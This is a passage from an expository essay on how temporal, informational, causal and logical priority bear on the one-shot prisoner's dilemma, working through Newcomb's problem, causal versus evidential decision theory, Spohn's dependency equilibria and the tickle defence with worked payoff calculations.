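# Logical and temporal priority in the prisoner's dilemma

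## The game and four ways one choice can come before another

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher designed it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. The game has since become the standard simple model of a conflict between private advantage and mutual benefit.

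A player reasoning about the prisoner's dilemma often starts by supposing that the other player has already decided. "Already" can mean earlier in time or earlier in the order in which facts explain one another, and the two readings can support opposite choices. The problem belongs to both decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

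### The payoff table

The players, Ann and Ben, play the game only once (it is "one-shot"). They are in separate rooms and cannot talk, and they will not meet later, so neither can repay or punish the other. Each either cooperates, which in the story means keeping silent, or defects, which means informing. Each cell lists Ben's payoff first.

| | Ann cooperates | Ann defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ben cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
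| Ben defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers measure how much each player wants an outcome, all things considered. If Ben would feel guilty about betraying Ann, the 3 already accounts for that. If his guilt were strong enough to lower the 3 below 2, he would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. For now only the ranking matters, so 300, 12, 1 and −5 would work as well as 3, 2, 1 and 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls this kind of scale ordinal. Once probabilities are involved, the distances between the numbers matter too, and the scale has to be cardinal.

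If Ann cooperates, Ben gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If she defects, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. He gets one more by defecting in either case. Game theorists say that one option dominates another when it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so defection dominates cooperation for Ben. It also dominates for Ann, because her payoffs mirror his. If both defect, they get 1 each, but they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

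One can also consider unilateral deviations, where one player's choice changes while every other choice stays fixed. A unilateral deviation from mutual cooperation raises Ben's payoff from 2 to 3, while one from mutual defection lowers it from 1 to 0. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating unilaterally, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game.

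Both checks hold Ann's choice constant while Ben's varies. Most of the dispute is about whether Ben is entitled to reason this way. He usually justifies it by saying that Ann has already decided, so her choice is fixed and only his is left to settle.

### Clocks and information

The plainest sense of "already" is temporal priority, where one choice happens earlier than another. Ann's choice has temporal priority if she writes her answer on Monday, the guard locks it in a drawer, and Ben writes his on Tuesday. Her choice also has informational priority if Ben knows what she chose when he chooses, say because the guard opened the drawer and showed him.

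Game theorists care about the information and largely ignore the clock. The Stanford entry gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns. One may commit itself months before the other, but if neither knows the other's plan when it decides, the game counts as simultaneous. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, a forum post about games between computer programs, lists four ways in which two decisions can stand to each other on this score: neither informs the other, A informs B, B informs A, or each tries to condition on the other. (The loop needs players who can inspect each other's reasoning, which two suspects in separate rooms cannot do.)

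Game theorists use information sets to represent what a player knows when choosing. In the tree for the Monday and Tuesday game, Ann moves at the top, and each of her two options leads to a node where Ben moves. Ben cannot tell which of his two nodes he is at, so they form one information set, and he must pick a single action for both. If the guard shows him Ann's answer, the only change to the tree is that each node becomes its own information set, so Ben can pick an action for each.

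Since the clock has no independent role, one can redraw the unseen game with Ben at the top and Ann underneath. Battigalli and Bonanno (1999), in *Synchronic information, knowledge and common knowledge in extensive games*, call this interchange of simultaneous moves an "inessential" transformation of the tree. They also note that the usual tree gives a player's information only at that player's own decision nodes, so it leaves out what Ben knows while Ann is writing. In recent work extending game trees to random processes, *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024) likewise specifies a decision problem by the flow of information about past choices and outside events, together with the available choices.

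Informational priority, by contrast, has a computable effect. A strategy is a complete plan for whatever the player might learn, so if Ben sees Ann's answer before choosing, he has four strategies instead of two.

| Ben's plan | Ann cooperates | Ann defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate regardless | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect regardless | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Copy Ann | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Do the opposite of Ann | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

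No plan ever gives Ben more than defecting regardless. Defection no longer dominates for Ann, though, because if Ben's plan is to copy her, she gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Standard theory still predicts mutual defection by backward induction, which works back from the last move. Ben will defect whatever Ann does, so she would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and she defects. But she now needs a premise about how Ben will respond, which she didn't need when he couldn't see her choice. If her answer stays in the drawer, answering a day before Ben doesn't have this effect. He has two plans again, and defection dominates for her as before.

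John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Early in the book they discussed information and a notion they called "preliminarity", but they then removed the order of moves from the analysis. Hammond (2007) collects the passages in *Beyond Normal Form Invariance*. In their simplified version, each player chooses a complete plan before play begins and submits it to an umpire "in absolute ignorance of the choices of the others", and the umpire works out the result. This reduces a game tree to a table with one row or column for each plan, and von Neumann and Morgenstern considered the two forms "strictly equivalent". In the table every player has one move and all the moves are simultaneous, so it cannot represent that Ann has already decided.

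The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry denies the equivalence because several different trees can share one table, and it recommends the table only where the order of play makes no difference to the outcome. Hammond cites experimental evidence from another game, the Battle of the Sexes, that moving first can matter even when the second player doesn't see the first move. In this game, two players want to end up at the same place but prefer different places. They get 2 and 1 at one place, 1 and 2 at the other, and nothing if they miss each other. The table is the same whoever moves first, but in the experiments the players end up at the first mover's favourite place more often.

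He explains that both players can work out what the first mover would announce if she could speak, namely that she has chosen her favourite option, and that the second mover then does best to follow. So timing alone can matter when there are two equilibria and the players need a way to choose between them. I doubt this helps anyone who hopes for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Hammond proves that any equilibrium of the game with such announcements is also a Nash equilibrium of the silent game, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma.

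### Causes and explanations

Ann's choice has causal priority over Ben's if it helps to bring his about. She could influence his choice by showing him her answer, but she could also influence it without his knowing what she chose. For example, her answer might put the guard in a bad mood, and the guard's mood might make Ben more inclined to inform, even though he does not know what caused it. An earlier choice does not always influence a later one. If Ann's answer is locked in a drawer, it may have no effect on Ben's choice.

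One fact is logically prior to another when it helps to explain or settle the other, whichever comes first in time. The philosopher William Lane Craig uses the distinction between logical and temporal priority to defend divine foreknowledge. According to a summary of his view on J. W. Wartick's blog, a statement about the future is true, and God knows it, before the event occurs. In the logical order, however, the event comes first, then the truth of the statement, then God's knowledge of that truth.

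The distinction also applies outside theology. On Monday someone says that the library will be shut on Friday, and on Friday a burst pipe shuts it. The remark came first, but the closure explains why the remark was true, and the remark's truth does not explain the burst pipe.

One thing depends counterfactually on another if it would have been different had the other been different. This dependence doesn't quite define logical priority, because it can be read in both directions even when the explanation runs only one way. For example, if the library had stayed open, the remark would have been false, but one can also say that the remark would have been false only if the library had stayed open.

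In *Robert Adams's New Anti-Molinist Argument* (1994), Craig also objects to the way the philosopher Robert Adams strings several "explanatory priorities" into one chain. Craig imagines a couple who decide to have children because they believe that any children of theirs would come to love God. The truth of that belief comes before the decision, as a reason for it. The decision comes before the children's existence, as a cause, and their existence comes before their loving God. If priority carried along the chain, the truth of the couple's belief would be explanatorily prior to the children's love, and Craig says he does not understand what that would mean. He suspects that any notion of explanation broad enough to cover all the links will be too weak to carry from the first to the last.

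The same mistake is easy to make with Ann and Ben. If Ben defects because he expects Ann to defect, his expectation is a reason for his choice. It does not follow that her choice explains his, since his expectation might be wrong or might not be based on anything she did. Two choices may also have no logical order. If two pupils write 56 for 7 × 8, the arithmetic they have learned explains both answers, and neither answer explains the other, even if one pupil finished an hour earlier.

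### What "suppose she has already decided" can mean

Ben might mean that he learns Ann's choice before making his own. The guard opens the drawer, Ben sees that she cooperated, and he compares 3 with 2. This is informational priority, and it means he is playing the game with four plans.

More often Ben doesn't know Ann's choice and assumes one in order to reason by cases. Defection gives him a higher payoff whether he assumes that she cooperated or that she defected, so he drops the assumption and keeps the conclusion. That last step is valid only if her choice does not vary with his in a way that matters. A student who argues "either I will pass or I will fail; if I pass, studying was wasted effort, and if I fail, it was wasted too" goes wrong because studying affects whether the student passes. Ben usually answers this worry by saying that Ann has already decided, which uses temporal priority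 to support an argument that did not mention time.

Ben could instead suppose that he cooperates and ask what Ann will turn out to have done, then ask the same question supposing that he defects. If the answer is the same both times, defecting gets him 3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0, so defection is better. If he concludes that her choice would match his, cooperating gets him 2 and defecting gets him 1, so cooperation is better. Ann could have written her answer on Monday in either case, so Ben can't tell from the date alone which comparison to make.

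The question "What would hers be?" still combines a question about evidence with one about dependence. Suppose a neighbour checks the forecast before leaving for work. Over 100 mornings, she carries an umbrella on 30, and it rains on 27 of those. It rains on 7 of the other 70. The conditional probability of rain is therefore 27/30, or 0.9, when she carries the umbrella and 7/70, or 0.1, when she doesn't, so her umbrella is good evidence of rain. But the rain doesn't depend on the umbrella. On a wet morning, the counterfactual "had she left it at home, it would have been dry" is false, however strong the correlation.

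Ben can be in the same position. Suppose he and Ann are so alike that they nearly always make the same choice. Then the probability that she cooperated is high given that he cooperates and low given that he defects. It may still be true that the paper in the drawer would have read the same if he had chosen differently on Tuesday. This kind of question is easy to answer for umbrellas but much harder for two people (or two copies of one person) going through the same reasoning.

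### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers usually study the difference between evidence and influence through a puzzle that William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick first analysed in print in 1969. A player may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor with a nearly perfect record has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the player would take both. The player knows all this except the forecast. Almost everyone who takes only the opaque box leaves with $1,000,000, while almost everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000. Yet whatever the opaque box now holds, taking both adds $1,000. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39.0 percent favoured taking both boxes and 31.2 percent favoured taking only the opaque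 one.

The predictor, unlike Ann, has no payoffs, so the puzzle is not strictly a game. David Lewis nevertheless argued that it is at bottom the same problem as the prisoner's dilemma, with the other player's choice in place of the forecast. The forecast is temporally prior to the player's choice but not informationally prior, because the player has not seen it. The choice cannot causally affect the forecast. It remains open whether the choice is logically prior to the forecast, as Friday's closure is to Monday's remark, or whether some earlier state of the player explains both.

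"Acausal" reasoning is reasoning about someone else's choice that one cannot causally influence. Ben reasons this way on Tuesday when he asks what his own choice implies about the answer Ann locked away on Monday. The term does not imply that anything travels backwards in time, and it does not favour cooperation. If Ben concludes that her answer will be the same whatever he does, and defects for that reason, he is also reasoning acausally.

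## Treating the other choice as fixed or as evidence

On Tuesday, Ben cannot change the answer that Ann locked away on Monday. According to causal decision theory, he should judge each act by what it would cause, holding fixed everything it cannot affect, including Ann's answer. If he reasons this way, he defects. According to evidential decision theory, he should judge each act by how well he can expect things to go given that he does it. He then cooperates if he thinks Ann's choice is likely enough to match his own.

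### The case for holding the other choice fixed

Nozick's argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is a dominance argument, like Ben's for defecting. Nothing the player does now will put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box or remove it, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whether or not the million is there.

Martin Gardner described the puzzle in *Scientific American* in July 1973, and Nozick replied to readers' letters in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). In the first 148 letters that tried to resolve it, 89 readers favoured taking only the opaque box, 37 favoured taking both, and the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. Many readers objected that dominance reasoning works only when the probabilities of the possible states do not vary with the act. The $1,000,000 is far more likely to be there if the player takes one box, so on this view the dominance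 argument does not apply.

Nozick had considered this objection in his original essay and rejected it because of the following case. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and if S is his father, the man will die of it too. The gene for the disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would slightly prefer academia whether or not he has the gene. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, sets out the payoffs.

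| | S is his father | T is his father |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate school | −20 | 100 |
| Baseball | −25 | 95 |

Graduate school is better by 5 in both columns, but choosing it is evidence that S is his father. Suppose the probability that S is his father is 0.9 if he chooses graduate school and 0.1 if he chooses baseball. Weighting the payoffs by these probabilities gives −8 for graduate school and 83 for baseball. Following these figures, he would give up the career he prefers to get better news about his health. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice can't change who his father is, only his estimate of who it is.

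Nozick did not think the example settled Newcomb's problem, because someone who answers a hard case by pointing to an easy one also has to explain why the hard case seems harder. He applied the same requirement to the other side. A reader, Robert Heppe, claimed that the puzzle is equivalent to a game in which the player moves first and openly. In that game the player should obviously take one box, because the money would be placed according to the choice. But Heppe would also have to explain why so many people think it matters that the money goes in first in the original puzzle.

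Nozick also imagined that the opaque box has a transparent side facing someone who wishes the player well. Whatever this person sees in the box, they hope the player takes both. Suppose a friend of Ben's looked in the drawer on Monday night and read Ann's choice. Whichever choice she read, she hopes Ben will defect, because he will then get 3 if Ann cooperated, and 1 rather than 0 if Ann defected. Ben doesn't know what his friend read, but he knows she hopes he will defect. Craig reports a sharper version by the philosopher Schlesinger. If taking one box were in the player's best interests, a fully informed friend who always advises what is in those interests would still advise taking both, and so would be advising against them, which is a contradiction.

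As stated, the argument depends on the word "already", but Nozick noticed that the timing is not essential. The predictor could make its forecast, the player could choose, and someone could then fill the box according to the forecast. In a passage that Craig quotes, Nozick concludes that the crucial fact is "whether the actions influence or affect which state obtains", not whether the state is already fixed.

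Suppose Ben writes his answer on Tuesday and Ann writes hers on Wednesday, without knowing his. Her answer is still open when he writes, but he has no more influence over it than if she had written it on Monday, so he has the same reason to defect. Now suppose that on Monday Ann wrote "do whatever Ben does" and the guard will carry out the instruction. Although she wrote first, Ben's choice determines whether she cooperates, so he gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Temporal priority is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the dominance argument to work, and an earlier date is useful only as a sign that Ben has no influence over Ann's choice.

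Some of Gardner's readers did care when the forecast was made, for a causal reason. They said they would try to settle on one box if the predictor made its forecast after they had started thinking about the problem, because their thinking might affect the forecast. If it came earlier, they would take both. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, therefore requires that the player have ample time to think after the boxes are filled, since otherwise the two theories might not conflict.

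Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, defend taking both boxes without relying on dominance. They offer counterexamples to the causal version of the dominance principle, and base their recommendation instead on a principle that connects rational choice with guidance and with maximising actual value.

### The dilemma as a Newcomb problem

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, states the prisoners' payoffs in the sums from Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. Payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 have the same structure. Defecting adds 1 to Ben's payoff whatever Ann does, and her cooperation adds 2. Defecting corresponds to taking the transparent box, and Ann's cooperation to the money in the opaque one.

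The remaining difference is that Newcomb's player gets the $1,000,000 if the predictor forecasts that he will take one box, while a prisoner gets it if the other prisoner cooperates. To remove this difference, Lewis first argues that a prediction need not come in advance, since people credit new scientific theories with predicting phenomena that scientists had already observed. All that matters is that the player cannot affect the prediction. He then argues that no one has to make a prediction. The money only has to depend on some process whose outcome could support one, and the process may go on "before, during, or after my choice".

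One way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same situation and see what it does. The replica need not be very good, because the two theories can conflict even when its predictions are little better than chance. The other prisoner is the most readily available replica of a prisoner.

Lewis also works out how reliable the process must be for the theories to disagree. Let r be the value of the $1,000 divided by the value of the $1,000,000. The player has one probability that the prediction is correct given that he takes the $1,000, and another given that he leaves it. The theories disagree when the average of the two exceeds (1 + r)/2. With Newcomb's money, this threshold is 0.5005. In Ann and Ben's game, defecting adds 1 and the other player's cooperation adds 2, so r is 1/2 and the threshold is 3/4.

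Lewis would defect no matter how alike the prisoners are or how certain they are that they will decide alike. He reasons that a prisoner's choice does not affect whether the other betrays him, and that betraying the other leaves him better off by the same amount either way. Lewis adds that nobody should dismiss Newcomb's problem as a fantasy, because prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

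Some philosophers deny that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. They object that Lewis ignores differences in what the agents know, as Badici (2023) reports in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*. Neal thinks the dilemma is closer to an impersonal variant of Newcomb's problem than to the standard one, though he too would defect.

### Unilateral deviation and the Nash equilibrium

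Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, turn the causal view into a general method. To evaluate an act, the agent weights each possible outcome by the probability that it would result if he performed the act. Let q be Ben's probability that Ann cooperates. Since his choice does not influence hers, he uses the same q for both of his options.

- Cooperating is worth 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q.
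- Defecting is worth 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q.

Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is. Ben doesn't even need to estimate it.

The test for a Nash equilibrium uses the same sum, because each player considers switching strategies "given that the other player sticks to his or her equilibrium strategy", as Spohn (2007) puts it in *Dependency Equilibria*. To test whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, one sets q to 1 for both of Ben's options, so only his strategy changes from one side of the comparison to the other.

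The fact that mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium gives an evidential reasoner no new reason to defect. He already accepts that Ben would gain by defecting if Ann's choice stayed the same. He objects to using the same q for both of Ben's options, as the definition of a Nash equilibrium requires regardless of how Ann and Ben are related.

Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium allows the players' choices to depend on each other, but mutual defection is still the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. A random device selects a pair of choices and tells each player only their own part. If it selects mutual cooperation half the time and mutual defection the other half, Ben, when told to cooperate, can infer that Ann was told the same. But the instructions form an equilibrium only if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys, and Ben would get 3 instead of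 2 by defecting while Ann cooperates.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

An evidential reasoner replaces q with the conditional probability that Ann cooperates given Ben's choice. Suppose Ben thinks that, whichever choice he makes, Ann will make the same one with probability p, the match probability.

- If he cooperates, he gets 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which is worth 2p.
- If he defects, he gets 1 with probability p and 3 otherwise, which is worth p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p.

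Cooperation is better when 2p > 3 − 2p, or p > 3/4. This is Lewis's threshold again.

| Match probability | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The threshold depends on the differences between the payoffs. If the payoffs were 300, 12, 1 and −5, cooperating would be better for Ben only if the match probability were above about 0.965.

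The disagreement is partly about how to divide up the possibilities. The causal argument puts Ann's two choices in the columns. Ben could use these columns instead:

| Ben's payoff | Ann makes the same choice | Ann makes the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ben cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Ben defects | 1 | 3 |

Neither row dominates. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, evidential and causal decision theory can use the same formula for expected utility but differ over which states may go into it. Evidential decision theorists require states whose probabilities do not vary with the act, and the columns above qualify when the probability of a match is the same for both acts. Causal decision theorists require states that the act does not causally affect. The columns do not qualify, because if Ann's paper says "cooperate", Ben's defecting causes their choices to differ.

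The share of pairs like Ben and Ann who make the same choice can be the wrong figure for p, because it can be high even if neither choice is evidence about the other. Suppose everyone defects 95 percent of the time, independently of their partner. Both players defect in about 90 percent of pairs and both cooperate in 0.25 percent, so their choices match over 90 percent of the time. But a player's partner cooperates only 5 percent of the time, whether the player cooperates or defects. Ben needs the probability that Ann cooperates to be more than 1/2 higher if he cooperates than if he defects. When p is the same for both choices, this means p must exceed 3/4.

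This calculation doesn't depend on when Ann chooses. If Ben's p is 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.8 to him whether Ann wrote her answer on Monday or will write it on Wednesday. The causal comparison, 1 + 2q against 2q, doesn't depend on timing either. So neither theory supports the idea that Ben should defect because Ann went first. The order could matter indirectly, by changing what he knows or can influence.

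If the guard shows Ann's answer to Ben, he no longer has an evidential reason to cooperate. Once he has read it, the probability that she cooperated is 1 or 0 whatever he does, so evidential and causal reasoners both defect. Similarly, Neal reports that advocates of evidential and causal decision theory widely favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem when the player can see into them, although some other decision theories do not recommend this.

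The friend who looked in the drawer can now also argue that Ben need not wait to see the answer, because he knows he would want to defect whichever answer he saw. An evidential reasoner replies that the probabilities of the two cases differ between Ben's options. If p is 0.9, the probability that Ann has cooperated is 0.9 given that Ben cooperates and 0.1 given that he defects. Cooperating lowers his payoff by 1 in either case, but it is evidence that he is in the better case. A causal reasoner accepts all these figures but answers that Ben is in one case or the other whatever he chooses, and that his choice determines only whether he gives up the 1.

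### Dependency equilibria

Ben can use the evidential sum to work out how to respond to a given match probability. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn wanted an equilibrium in which both players reason this way and their beliefs are consistent with each other. He had the idea 24 years before he published the 2007 paper, but at first put it aside because he doubted that it made sense.

A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of choices in which any choice a player makes with positive probability has the highest conditional expected payoff available to that player. The probabilities represent beliefs about the players rather than random choices by the players. If Ben might cooperate or defect, both choices must have the same conditional expected payoff for him.

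Spohn works through the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In one family of equilibria, each player cooperates with probability x, and the four outcomes have these probabilities:

| | Ann cooperates | Ann defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ben cooperates | ½x(1 + x) | ½x(1 − x) |
| Ben defects | ½x(1 − x) | ½(1 − x)(2 − x) |

When x = 1/2, both cooperate with probability 0.375, both defect with the same probability, and each of the mixed outcomes has probability 0.125. If Ben cooperates, Ann cooperates with probability 0.375/0.5 = 0.75, and his expected payoff is 1.5. If he defects, she cooperates with probability 0.125/0.5 = 0.25, and his expected payoff is again 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1.5. This is the case where the match probability is exactly 3/4.

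For other values of x, Ann cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 if Ben does and x/2 if he doesn't. These probabilities always differ by 1/2, so Ben is indifferent between his options. Each gives him an expected payoff of 1 + x, which rises from 1 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1.

At x = 1 both players are certain to cooperate. Defection then has probability zero, so calculating a probability conditional on it would mean dividing by zero. Spohn avoids this by approaching certainty through a sequence of distributions in which every outcome has a positive probability. If mutual defection has a tiny probability and the mixed outcomes have far smaller ones, a defector almost certainly faces another defector and expects a payoff of about 1, while a cooperator expects about 2. In the limit, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

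Later work in algebraic geometry has reconsidered these boundary cases. *Dependency equilibria* (2024) proposes two alternative definitions for them, and *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that under one stricter definition, some Nash equilibria no longer count as dependency equilibria. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends the concept to games in which players have private information, and proves that in these games a dependency equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium when the players' actions are independent. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) covers cases between Nash and dependency equilibria, using a graph to record which players' choices depend on one another.

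The concept of dependency equilibrium does not determine which distribution Ben should believe in. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, and if he is convinced that Ann will defect whatever he does, he should defect too. The concept shows that both players can cooperate while maximising conditional expected utility, but Ben still needs some reason to think that their choices depend on each other in a way that favours cooperation.

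Spohn admits that the dependence looks like "causal nonsense", because there would be a loop if Ann's choice depended causally on Ben's and his on hers. He answers that a common cause can correlate two choices without either influencing the other. He locates this cause in the players' decision situations, meaning their beliefs, desires and view of the game, and suggests that these are somehow jointly caused and "entangled". The players can maintain the entanglement and cooperate, or break it and defect.

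A causal decision theorist will ask whether Ann would still cooperate if Ben defected. If she would, Ben gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting, which is as tempting as ever. Spohn hopes to answer this with a theory of commitment that includes the agent's own decision situation in the model, but the paper only sketches the theory.

### Common causes and the "tickle" reply

The best-known objection to evidential decision theory also relies on a common cause. In the smoking lesion problem, a gene separately causes smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Someone who knows this slightly prefers to smoke and strongly prefers not to have cancer. Smoking is evidence of the gene, so evidential decision theory apparently advises against it. Almost everyone thinks this advice is bad, according to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's defence of the theory.

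Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses structural equations to state the difference between the theories. Each equation gives one variable as a function of its causes. In his version smoking may also cause some cancer, but the gene works the same way. Observing that a person smokes leaves all the equations in place and makes the gene more likely. To work out what would happen if the person were to smoke, one replaces the equation for smoking with the value "yes", which leaves the gene's equation and probability unchanged. Evidential decision theory uses the expected utility conditional on the observed act, while causal decision theory uses the expected utility after the substitution.

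Ann and Ben might be alike because a shared upbringing influences both of their choices. Substituting "defect" into the equation for Ben's choice leaves their upbringing and Ann's choice as they were. On the causal view, cooperating to have a cooperative partner is the same error as giving up cigarettes to avoid having the gene.

Evidential decision theorists usually answer with the "tickle defence", which Ahmed endorses. The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge, which they can notice before acting on it. Suppose that 50 people in a population of 100 carry the gene, and that 40 of the carriers and 10 of the others have the urge. Of the people with the urge, 80 percent smoke, whether or not they carry the gene. Of the people without the urge, 10 percent smoke.

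| | Smokers carrying the gene | Non-smokers carrying the gene |
|---|---|---|
| People with the urge | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| People without the urge | 1 of 5 | 9 of 45 |
| Everyone | 33 of 45 | 17 of 55 |

In the whole population, 73 percent of smokers carry the gene and only 31 percent of non-smokers do. But among people with the urge, 80 percent of both smokers and non-smokers carry it. Someone who has noticed the urge already has evidence that they probably carry the gene, and smoking adds nothing to that evidence. So an evidential reasoner who takes this into account smokes.

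The reply creates a problem for anyone who wants to cooperate on evidential grounds. Suppose that Ann and Ben's upbringing gave them both an inclination to cooperate, and Ben notices his. He might conclude that Ann will cooperate with probability 0.85 whether or not he follows his inclination. His expected payoff is then 1.7 if he cooperates and 2.7 if he defects. Their similarity still leads him to expect that Ann will cooperate, but it no longer gives him a reason to cooperate.

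Neal holds that Newcomb's problem includes a corresponding requirement that nothing the player knows while deliberating may change the probability that the forecast is correct given either choice. He shows how this can fail with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. She learns nothing new from her choice, and both theories recommend taking both boxes.

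Private knowledge can also weaken the evidence without removing it. Neal models a predictor that sorts people into categories and is right 70 percent of the time. In one simulation, a player knows she belongs to a 20 percent minority that the predictor does not distinguish from everyone else. She should put the probability of a correct forecast at about 56 percent. An evidential reasoner would still take one box, because the threshold with Newcomb's payoffs is 50.05 percent. In Ann and Ben's game, where the threshold is 75 percent, even the original 70 percent would be too low.

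Neal also uses these models to answer the common complaint that Newcomb's problem is unrealistic. Ahmed had called it science fiction, and José Luis Bermúdez had challenged its defenders to describe a realistic case in full. Neal answers that a predictor with ordinary biographical data could easily be accurate enough for the theories to conflict, and that a player who doesn't know which categories the predictor uses has little reason to think herself an exception. He thinks it is clear that she should take both boxes in such a case. A reader who finds it equally clear that she should take one box would also accept his probabilities, so the models are stronger evidence that the conflict can really arise than that Neal's choice is right.

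The tickle defence defeats the case for cooperating unless Ben can learn something about Ann from his final choice that he could not have learned from his inclinations. This is hard to believe if they merely grew up together. It is more plausible if they get from their inclinations to a choice in similar ways, which is the kind of likeness Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality requires.

### Which players end up richer

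People who take one box usually leave with far more money than people who take both, and they sometimes taunt the others with "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" (Lewis, *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, 1981).

The same comparison is possible for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that among 100 pairs of players, both cooperate in 45, both defect in 45, and the players differ in the remaining 10. The match probability is then 0.9. The 100 cooperators receive an average of 1.8, and the 100 defectors receive an average of 1.2. An evidential reasoner sees this difference as a reason for Ben to cooperate.

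A causal reasoner points out that each of the cooperators would have received 1 more by defecting if their partner's choice had stayed the same. They did well because of who they were playing with. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, made this point about Newcomb's problem. He said one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people, when they should compare what one person would get from each option.

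Lewis similarly replies that those who take both boxes never had a choice about having $1,000,000, because the money was not there when they chose. He quotes Gibbard and Harper, who say that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will be rich.

Lewis then argues that one-boxers don't have to accept this. Suppose the predictor changes sides and announces that it will put $1,000,000 in the box only for people who make the evidentially irrational choice, whichever that is. If the player believes the announcement, making that choice is excellent evidence that the money is there, so the choice becomes evidentially rational and the story contradicts itself. An evidential reasoner therefore cannot expect, at least in advance, to lose out by choosing rationally, and can go on treating the winnings as a sign of who is right. Causal reasoners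 can go on denying that the winnings are such a sign, so Lewis calls the dispute a standoff.

Gibbard and Harper tried to rebut the argument that two-boxers in Newcomb's problem are irrational because they end up poorer. They changed the case so that the players can see the money before they choose. *Riches and Rationality* presents their argument as a conversation between Chloe, who defends the causal view, and Erica, who defends the evidential one. In the changed case, Erica takes both boxes and still ends up poorer than Fred, who found $1,000,000 in his. Chloe asks why being poorer should show that she was irrational in the original problem if it doesn't show that Erica was irrational in this one. Erica replies, as Ahmed does, that the comparison is fair only between people who have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. She and Fred had different evidence, because she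 knew that her box was empty and he knew that his was full, but she and Chloe faced the same choice in the original problem.

*Two-boxing is irrational* instead examines what a two-boxer is trying to achieve. Once he expects to take both boxes, he expects to get only $1,000. The only aim he can give is to get more than he would if he took one box. The paper argues that such an aim cannot justify an act unless it leads to an aim he can state without the "would". A causal decision theorist can reject this principle because she thinks choosing always consists in comparing what would happen under each option.

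Sjölander complains that people often claim one theory does better than another without saying what doing better means. He proposes a test: imagine an intervention, such as an education policy, that makes a whole population follow one theory, and measure how well the population does. He shows that, under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is one of his own, in which agents choose the act that, according to their model, would give them the most personal utility. This is an exact standard for decisions against nature. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, a policy that makes everyone follow the same theory changes Ann's choice along with Ben's. The test would then compare 2 each with 1 each, whereas a causal reasoner would ask what happens when Ben's choice changes and Ann's does not.

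## Identical reasoners and the outcomes that are logically possible

If Ann and Ben reason alike, Ben has an argument for cooperating that does not depend on how often similar pairs have matched in the past:

1. Ann and I face the same problem and reason about it in the same way, so we will make the same choice.
2. The only possible outcomes are therefore mutual cooperation and mutual defection.
3. I get 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection.
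4. So I should cooperate.

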